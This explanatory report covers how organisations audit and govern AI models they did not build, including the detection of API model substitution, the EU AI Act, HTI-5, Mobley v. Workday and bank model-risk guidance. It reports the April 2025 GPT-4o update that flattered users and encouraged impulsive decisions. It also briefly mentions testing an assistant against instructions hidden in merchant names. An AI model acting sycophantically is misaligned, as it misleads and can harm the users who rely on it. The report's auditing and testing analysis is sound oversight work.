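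In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one company's offer of one model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed them all. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and says the company didn't see the research before publication.

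Answers can differ without being worse. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. A buyer who finds a difference still has to run its own test set to learn whether the answers are worse.

Dishonest sellers can make detection harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling a compressed model from the original. Asking a model for its name helped little, because its answers didn't reliably show its size or whether it was compressed, and a system prompt could make it give a different model's name. A seller could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, which is another reason to keep a test set private.

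The seller could also mix a cheaper model in with the real one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many requests a buyer then needs. If the seller swaps a share *ε* of answers, and a swapped answer gives itself away with probability *q*, then the buyer has to send

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* × *q*)

requests to keep the chance of missing the swap down to *δ*. With a 10 percent swap, a one-in-five chance of recognising a swapped answer and *δ* at 5 percent, that is about 150 requests. The real difficulty is that genuine answers can look suspicious too.

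Honest sellers add to that difficulty because they use different settings, such as how much randomness to allow or how strongly to discourage repetition, and seldom document them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that adjusts for such settings and then counts the answers that still look strange. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 percent swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When the researchers allowed for the same variety of honest settings in two earlier tests, including a version of Gao and colleagues' method, neither detected the 10 percent swap at all. The company designed the comparison and adapted the earlier tests, so the results may overstate the new test's advantage. The new test also failed completely in one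 case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents the other earlier test. Like API-TAIL, it needs a genuine copy of the model to run locally, which nobody outside the developer has for GPT or Claude. For those models, a customer can use answers it collected from the model earlier as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. That reveals a change since the first sample, but not whether the first sample came from the right model. Cryptographic or hardware-based proof would be stronger, but schemes such as *IMMACULATE* (2026) need the supplier to take part.

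The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which offer cheap access to models such as GPT-5 or get round regional restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers and tested three. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", the characteristic way it answers certain questions. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 percent right through the official interface and about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that a failed fingerprint check is evidence of a substituted model but not proof, and they don't apply their results to the other 14 services.

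### How often interfaces change

Two studies tracked ordinary commercial interfaces over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities that some interfaces report for each possible next word. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for a single word of the reply. These fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Testing 189 endpoints every hour requires a threshold this strict to limit false alarms.

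They found 37 probable changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. 34 of them affected open models, whose users might expect the most stability. Two of the providers they asked, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. By the 3/*n* rule, that is still consistent with a rate as high as one change per endpoint every 2.3 years.

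At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks by this method would cost about 14 cents per endpoint a year, but only 23 percent of the endpoints on a large marketplace reported the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the words the model returns. It uses prompts for which two different words are almost equally likely to come first in the response. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so the model starts giving one of the words every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many weights.

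Neither method can show whether a change comes from a new model or new hardware, or whether it is an improvement. An insurer could use either one as a cheap first check and run its full test set whenever the check detects a change.

### Two faults that the developers' own tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had recognized a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

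OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

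A customer whose test set contained only factual questions might have got good results too. To catch this fault, the insurer would have needed prompts in which the user is wrong, such as one where a claimant insists that the policy covers a loss it excludes. It would also have needed to test often, since a weekly run on Wednesdays would have missed the update. OpenAI describes the update as a change to ChatGPT, so a customer using a pinned version through the paid interface may never have received it. A firm whose staff used ChatGPT itself probably had no such protection.

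Pinning would not have helped with the faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, because they were in the infrastructure that runs the model. On 5 August 2025, the company began mistakenly sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and it affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second bug, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

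Anthropic announced on 12 September, in a series of customer notices titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes of problems with Claude's output, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. It says that it never lowers quality because of demand. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

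If half of the misdirected requests failed when they would otherwise have succeeded, the insurer's failure rate would at first have risen from 2 to 2.4 percent. Detecting such a small rise takes about 21,000 cases per round. In the worst hour, the rate would have been 10 percent, which a test with about 130 cases would probably detect. The insurer therefore had little chance of noticing the problem in early August, but a good chance at the end of the month if it happened to test at the right time.

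These calculations assume that each request had the same chance of going wrong, but once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. A customer could therefore have received a run of bad answers while its own test ran on a healthy server and passed. Reviewing live answers would have been more likely to catch the problem.

The stray characters were much easier to detect. A few lines of code can flag any Thai in the answer to an English question, and Anthropic has since added a similar check. Running the same test on two platforms would also have helped, because a gap between the results would have suggested that the weights were not the cause. At its peak, the misrouting affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004 percent on Google's.

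### Late outcomes, shared errors and rare harms

Outcomes are the best evidence that a model is failing, but they can come too late to be useful. Suppose an insurer's model handles 100 claims a day and its error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent. If a wrongly rejected claim takes six months to be reversed on appeal, the insurer will have made about 360 additional mistakes before the first of them is reversed. Many outcomes are never reported at all. A customer who believes an assistant's wrong answer doesn't complain, so a persuasive assistant could draw fewer complaints as its answers get worse.

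Human review is quicker but expensive, so many deployers have a second language model grade the answers. The grader misses some failures and wrongly flags some good answers. If it catches 80 percent of failures and flags 1 percent of good answers, a rise in the true failure rate from 2 to 4 percent is measured as a rise from 2.6 to 4.2 percent, which is clear enough to raise an alarm. But the grader may make the same mistakes as the assistant, especially if both are the same model. If the additional failures all come from an exclusion clause that both misread, the grader misses them all and the measured rate stays at 2.6 percent.

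To detect this, people have to check a random sample of the answers the grader passed. A grader from a different developer may help, though it could still misread the same clause. The insurer should also pin the grader's version. If an update made the grader wrongly flag 3 percent of good answers, the measured rate would rise to 4.5 percent even though the assistant hadn't changed.

Random sampling is almost useless for very rare harms. Suppose the assistant gives 20,000 answers a day and 1 in 100,000 does serious damage. That is one harmful answer every five days, but a reviewer who reads 100 random answers a day would find one about every three years. The insurer will do better to review the cases where serious damage is possible, such as every payment above 1,000 euros, and to stage attacks on the assistant. It can also set a payment limit in the payment software, which will hold even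 if the model changes and nobody notices.

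## Legal duties between developers and deployers

A deployer can monitor a model without the developer's help, but it needs a contract or a law to make the developer hand over test results. Small customers can rarely negotiate such a contract. The European Union has the most detailed law on what developers must tell the firms that build on their models, though many of the law's other duties don't start until December 2027 or later. The United States has a few narrower rules, and in October 2026 it repealed one that was useful to hospitals.

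### What the EU makes developers tell others

The EU's AI Act calls whoever puts a model or system on the market its provider. It treats general-purpose models separately from finished systems, so the patient-summary example has two providers. The developer is the model's provider, the software firm that built the product is a "downstream provider", and the hospital is a deployer.

*Article 53* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires the developer's documentation to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. *Annex XII* sets the documentation's minimum contents.

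| Item in Annex XII | Use in recomputing a risk figure |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | None, but it shows whether the developer had the use in mind |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | None |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Slight, for identifying the version |
| Interaction with other hardware and software, and relevant software versions | Slight, for recreating the test conditions |
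| Architecture and number of parameters | None |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | None, but it shows whether a long patient record would fit |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | None |
| Type, origin and curation of the data for training, testing and validation | Some, for comparing the test cases with the deployer's own |

Only the last item helps much, and "testing" there may not include the cases used to calculate a published error rate. The annex doesn't require the definition of a failure, the counts of right and wrong answers, results by subgroup, the number of attempts or the system prompt. A developer could supply every item the annex lists and still leave the software firm unable to calculate the hospital's risk.

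Article 53 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to document their evaluation results for the regulator rather than deployers. The results go in a technical file that the developer gives on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Developers can voluntarily follow the Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* collects the required information in one place and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers their items without being asked, but the authorities receive theirs only on request.

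The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* lets a downstream provider ask the developer for further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations in its own product. The developer should normally answer within 14 days. The software firm could ask how long the test documents were and what counted as an error. However, the developer can still protect its trade secrets, and it may not have signed the code. In summer 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which the European Commission says concerns just the few developers of the most advanced models.

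Article 53 gives the hospital no rights, because the hospital only uses a finished product. The duty to document also doesn't cover models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An insurer that downloads a small open model may therefore have no right to any of the items in the table.

### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

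The EU AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or set prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider of such a system in three ways: selling it under its own name, substantially modifying it, or repurposing a system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

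The insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk while it answers questions about car and home policies. If the insurer used it to set health insurance premiums, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing the model's weights, and would itself have to test and document the system.

The original supplier must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A supplier can thus avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms, while the insurer keeps all of its own duties. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The insurer could use this agreement to get some test results, but only from a supplier willing to sell for high-risk uses.

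CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under Commission guidelines of 18 July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out the original amount, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. Under the Code, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

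Very few deployers will cross that line. A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments the model reads in training. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters about the same, so the deployer can simply compare tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and a third of that is 5 trillion. If an insurer fine-tunes the model on 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, it uses 2.4 million tokens, about two million times too few to count.

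Yet in Cao and colleagues' experiments, 1,600 general instructions or coding tasks were enough to badly weaken this model's refusals. The compute threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it's a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A firm could weaken a model's refusals and pass it on without having to give anyone new documentation under Article 53.

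### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

For high-risk systems, the Act gives deployers much better information than Annex XII gives downstream providers. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it, known circumstances that could create risks, relevant information about the test data and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. These include several of the items a deployer needs to recompute a figure, but a provider could still choose a flattering metric or leave out the raw counts.

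The deployer also has duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, monitor how the system works and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. After a serious incident, such as a death, it must inform the provider immediately, and the provider generally has 15 days to report to the authorities.

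These reports could help developers identify rare failures, which a single deployer may see once at most. They are less likely to reveal a gradual decline. For example, a credit model's error rate could rise from 2 to 4 percent without any single decision looking like a serious incident. The deployer is supposed to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the provider's instructions are vague, the monitoring probably will be too.

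### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the package in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

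| Duty | Starts | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for those who build on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Commission enforcement against developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 | No |

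The software firm can therefore demand documentation from the developer now. If the developer doesn't supply it, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But a bank that buys a credit score can't yet rely on Article 13 to find out how accurate the score is.

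The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only bought time. The missing standards partly support this argument, because a provider that has to declare its system's accuracy in 2027 still has no agreed way to measure it.

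### Clinical software in the United States

For almost two years, American hospitals had a stronger right to information about predictive models than European hospitals did. A federal rule known as HTI-1 applied to government-certified health-record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, if this software came with a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert, its maker had to show users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plans. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

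The attributes would have helped a hospital considering the Epic Sepsis Model in 2020. It could have asked whose records Epic had used and how Epic had tested the model. But the rule didn't require a particular performance metric, so Epic could probably have met the performance item with its AUC range alone. For some attributes, such as validation on outside data, a developer could also state that it had no information.

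In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed to drop these requirements, and on 26 October 2026 it issued the final rule, HTI-5. According to Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, ONC scaled back its wider overhaul of certification. The rule still removes the AI provisions, including both the source attributes and the duty to manage risk. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, except for a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027.

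*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports projected savings of $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria and revises seven more, so it doesn't show what the AI disclosures cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of electronic health record software, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention the AI provisions.

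Yesil (2026) argues in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that health systems will now have to develop their own ways to vet clinical AI. The Michigan study suggests they needed to anyway. But a university hospital can do this far more easily than a small rural one, which may have had little besides the list of attributes to rely on. Hospitals can still ask for the items on that list in their contracts.

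### State laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For each new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to set a 72-hour limit for such reports from January 2027.

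These laws do little to help the insurer. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Wrong advice about flood cover falls far short of that. A deployer can at least learn from the published reports which languages a model supports and which uses its developer forbids.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a two-page White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The controls cover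 the models' alignment and their abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.

On 3 December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

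The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. METR doubted that Anthropic's monitoring catches most of what it should. An auditor with good access could check this at any company, but under the accord the auditor reports to the board, so customers would learn the findings only if the company chose to publish them.

### Mobley v. Workday

When the law doesn't specify who must check a model, a court may have to decide who is responsible after it causes harm. The leading American example is a case about software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In 2023, he sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

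Workday argued that federal employment law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it is only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on another basis in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and a company can be an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this, because he claimed that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria by rote. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job.

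Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who went to a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable.

The reasoning suits third-party models well, since the vendor may be the only one who knows how the tool works. But Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, and a claim that a practice has an unjustified unequal effect doesn't require intent. The vendor and the employer can therefore both be liable for the same rejection. Connecticut has gone further with a law, in force since October 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026),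 in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that Workday's software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

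The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises two filings of 10 November in which Workday asks the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes, which could include millions of applicants. Workday argues that responsibility would have to be settled job by job, because each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

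Workday has a good point about configuration. If two employers set up the same tool differently, its effect on older applicants could differ too, as the sepsis model's performance did between hospitals. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker, because most applications fail at either kind of employer. If a tool cut an older applicant's chance of success from 4 to 2 percent, someone who made ten applications would most likely get nothing either way (the chance of getting nothing would rise from 66 to 82 percent). A proper test would compare success rates by age at the two groups of employers. Workday says that the data in the case doesn't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

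No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday really acted as the employers' agent. An employer that wants to know its own exposure can calculate an impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of one group that the tool selects / share of the most-selected group

New York City requires employers to get an independent audit before using such tools, but the audit has to calculate this ratio only for sex, race and ethnicity. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on data from the vendor's other customers. This gives new buyers a starting point, but their own applicants may be quite different from those in the data.

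### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The economic case for compulsory disclosure is that a developer measures something once and all its customers can use the result. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 5,000 dollars finding out what the vendor already had on file, they would waste 5 million dollars. Most would go without the information instead. Large customers can bargain for it, so a legal duty mainly helps small ones. Disclosure also lets buyers compare products before they commit to one.

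However, complying with any rule costs money, and a fixed cost hurts small developers most. Disclosure can also help attackers, though most of the information a deployer needs would not. A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing, since a company that never measures its model's error rate in Spanish has no such result to disclose. A law can avoid this by requiring the test as well, but then compliance costs more, and somebody has to choose the test.

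The objection about paperwork is harder to answer, because regulators can check whether a form is complete much more easily than whether its information is useful. Annex XII requires developers to disclose how many parameters a model has, but not how many errors it makes. HTI-1 required better information, but a nurse who gets an alert has no time to read 31 attributes, and many hospitals have nobody who could use them to estimate how well the model would work for their own patients.

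How well a disclosure rule can work depends on the kind of model. For a single-purpose tool, such as a sepsis alert or a credit score, a short compulsory list would give buyers most of the information they need, because the same few counts and definitions matter to all of them. For a general-purpose model, no fixed list of results will suit an insurer, a hospital and a school. The Code's duty to answer a customer's specific questions is more promising for these models, provided it also covers developers who haven't signed the Code and customers who only use the finished product.

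## How a deploying organisation governs a model it did not build

A deployer's own staff have to read whatever documents the supplier provides, decide whether to use the model, and switch it off if it fails. NIST has general guidance on this work. American bank regulators have published more detailed guidance since 2011 and rewrote much of it in 2026.

### NIST's guidance on third-party models

Two recommended outcomes in NIST's framework cover models from outside the organisation. Under MANAGE 3.1, an organisation regularly monitors the risks and benefits of third-party resources, and applies and documents controls. Under MANAGE 3.2, it includes pre-trained models in its routine monitoring and maintenance.

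In the playbook to the framework, NIST suggests that the organisation list a pre-trained model in its inventory of AI systems and monitor the model's performance "independently and continually". The organisation should document and fix the risks it finds, and retire any model whose risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance. It should also monitor the components connected to the model. In the hospital example, a change in how the software firm shortens records could make the summaries worse, even if the model stayed the same.

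NIST lists an inconsistent release schedule, sparse documentation and incomplete management of software changes as warning signs in third-party systems generally. A buyer can look for all three before signing a contract, without access to the model. NIST also recommends giving suppliers and users a way to report vulnerabilities and biases.

The playbook doesn't specify a metric, a monitoring frequency, or a threshold for retiring a model. One insurer could test its assistant every day and stop using it at a 5 percent error rate, another could test once a year and never stop using it, and both could say they were following NIST. This is partly unavoidable in voluntary guidance for every industry, but an organisation can't retire models for exceeding its tolerance until it has written that tolerance down. NIST does recommend setting thresholds for deactivating a system and criteria for bringing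 it back. It plans to update the playbook after it revises the framework.

### Model risk guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk (SR 11-7) with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, such as a credit score, but not simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

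How closely a bank should manage a model depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the output) with purpose. A simple scorecard used to decide on 5 billion dollars of mortgages is therefore more material than an elaborate neural network used to choose who gets a newsletter. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

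A bank normally validates a model before first using it. It assesses whether the design and assumptions make sense, and compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes. It then keeps monitoring the model because customers, products and markets change. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

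The agencies also want "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. Banks could easily neglect standing. An analyst's correct conclusion that a purchased model is poor may not change anything if the report goes to the manager who bought it.

In the section on vendor products, the agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model, but say the same principles apply. The bank should understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, check its results against outcomes, and justify any customisation. The agencies don't explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor won't describe. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor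 models among the main changes from 2011.

The guidance defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. This fits the agencies' concern with the soundness of banks, but it can miss harm to customers. If a bank rejects a good borrower because of a purchased credit score, it loses a little interest and may never discover the mistake, but the borrower may be unable to buy a house.

SR 26-2 also has little legal force. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not complying, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance replaces detailed duties for boards and auditors with higher-level principles.

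It also leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions. The agencies call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and say that a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these kinds. Banks therefore no longer have a single framework under which to defend such models, but their legal duties have not changed. A contributor to the community blog of FINOS, an open-source group for the financial industry, points out that fair-lending law and the rules on explaining credit refusals still apply to a language model that helps decide on loans.

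### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for the examiners who inspect banks, mainly covering the models SR 26-2 leaves out. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves by it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the questions its examiner may ask.

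The OCC divides the subject into 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

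The OCC places vendor risk under assurance, together with testing, documentation and internal audit. This suits purchased models, because the bank has to weigh a supplier's statements against its own tests. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises how vendor use also affects other components. A bank may consider a model's origin when it classifies the risk, and review privacy again when the provider changes. It may also adapt the scope and frequency of its model risk work if it relies on third-party models or models that suppliers update continuously.

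The OCC suggests that monitoring metrics and thresholds reflect how serious a failure would be, how much the system does on its own, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do material harm. For example, an assistant with a steady 2 percent error rate could still begin to show customers each other's accounts once a month, and the average wouldn't reveal it. Testing also depends on how material the use is. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but the bank has to choose its own error rates and stopping points.

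Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published state examiners' own guide, which contains questions, documents and risk tiers.

### One purchased model from inventory to retirement

Suppose a bank with $8 billion in assets buys an assistant that handles disputed card payments. A software firm built it on a commercial language model. When a customer reports a charge they don't recognise, the assistant reads the account history and either refunds the money or rejects the claim. It handles 300 disputes a day. The bank's inventory entry might look like this.

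| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Deciding card disputes of up to 100 dollars |
| Excluded uses | Larger disputes, closing accounts, advice on credit |
| Origin | The software firm, the model's developer, the pinned version and the supplier's list of components |
| Access | Twelve months of card transactions, and the refund system with a cap of 100 dollars |
| Owner | The head of card disputes, by name |
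| Risk tier | High |
| Latest test | Date, version, number of cases and errors |
| Stop rule | Errors above 5 percent, or any disclosure of another customer's data |
| Fallback | Staff decide disputes by hand |
| Expected end | The date when the supplier withdraws the pinned version |

If the assistant refunded every claim, the bank would lose at most 30,000 dollars a day, which is the refund cap multiplied by the daily number of disputes. Wrong rejections are worse, because many customers would give up and the bank wouldn't learn of the mistake. The bank could therefore put the assistant in its highest risk tier for as long as the assistant can reject claims by itself. If the assistant could only approve refunds and had to pass every other case to staff, a middle tier might be enough, even though the model would be the same.

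Before using the assistant, the bank tests it on 1,000 past disputes. Two experienced reviewers first agree on the right answers, since the original decisions may have been wrong. Suppose the assistant gets 25 wrong, compared with 20 for the original staff decisions. The assistant's true error rate is then probably no higher than about 3.7 percent. The bank also tests it on disputes with instructions hidden in the merchant's name, and on identical disputes from customers with different names. It then runs the assistant silently beside its staff for two weeks. The head of card disputes chose the product and presumably wants it to succeed, so someone else should judge the results and have the power to block the launch. A small bank may have to pay an outsider to do this.

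The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* usefully proposes checking whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent without making a phone call. A committee doesn't count. The accountable person also needs deputies who are authorised to stop the assistant at night.

**Stop threshold.** The bank can derive this from its costs. If the assistant saves *c* dollars of staff time per dispute, a wrong decision costs *L* dollars, and the error rates of the assistant and the staff are *e* and *e*₀, then

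net saving per dispute = *c* − *L* × (*e* − *e*₀)

The assistant saves 6 dollars per decision, each error costs 150 dollars, and staff make errors 2 percent of the time, so the saving falls to zero when the assistant's error rate reaches 6 percent. The bank stops at 5 percent to leave a margin, because a rise takes time to notice. If errors jumped to 10 percent and the bank took five days to react, the assistant would make about 120 more wrong decisions than staff would have. The log has to be good enough for the bank to find and correct these cases.

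The cost of an error has to include what the customer loses. If the bank counted only its own money, a wrongly rejected refund could look like a gain, and a bank following the formula would tolerate more of them. The bank also can't weigh a breach of the law against savings, so it should stop the assistant the first time certain failures happen.

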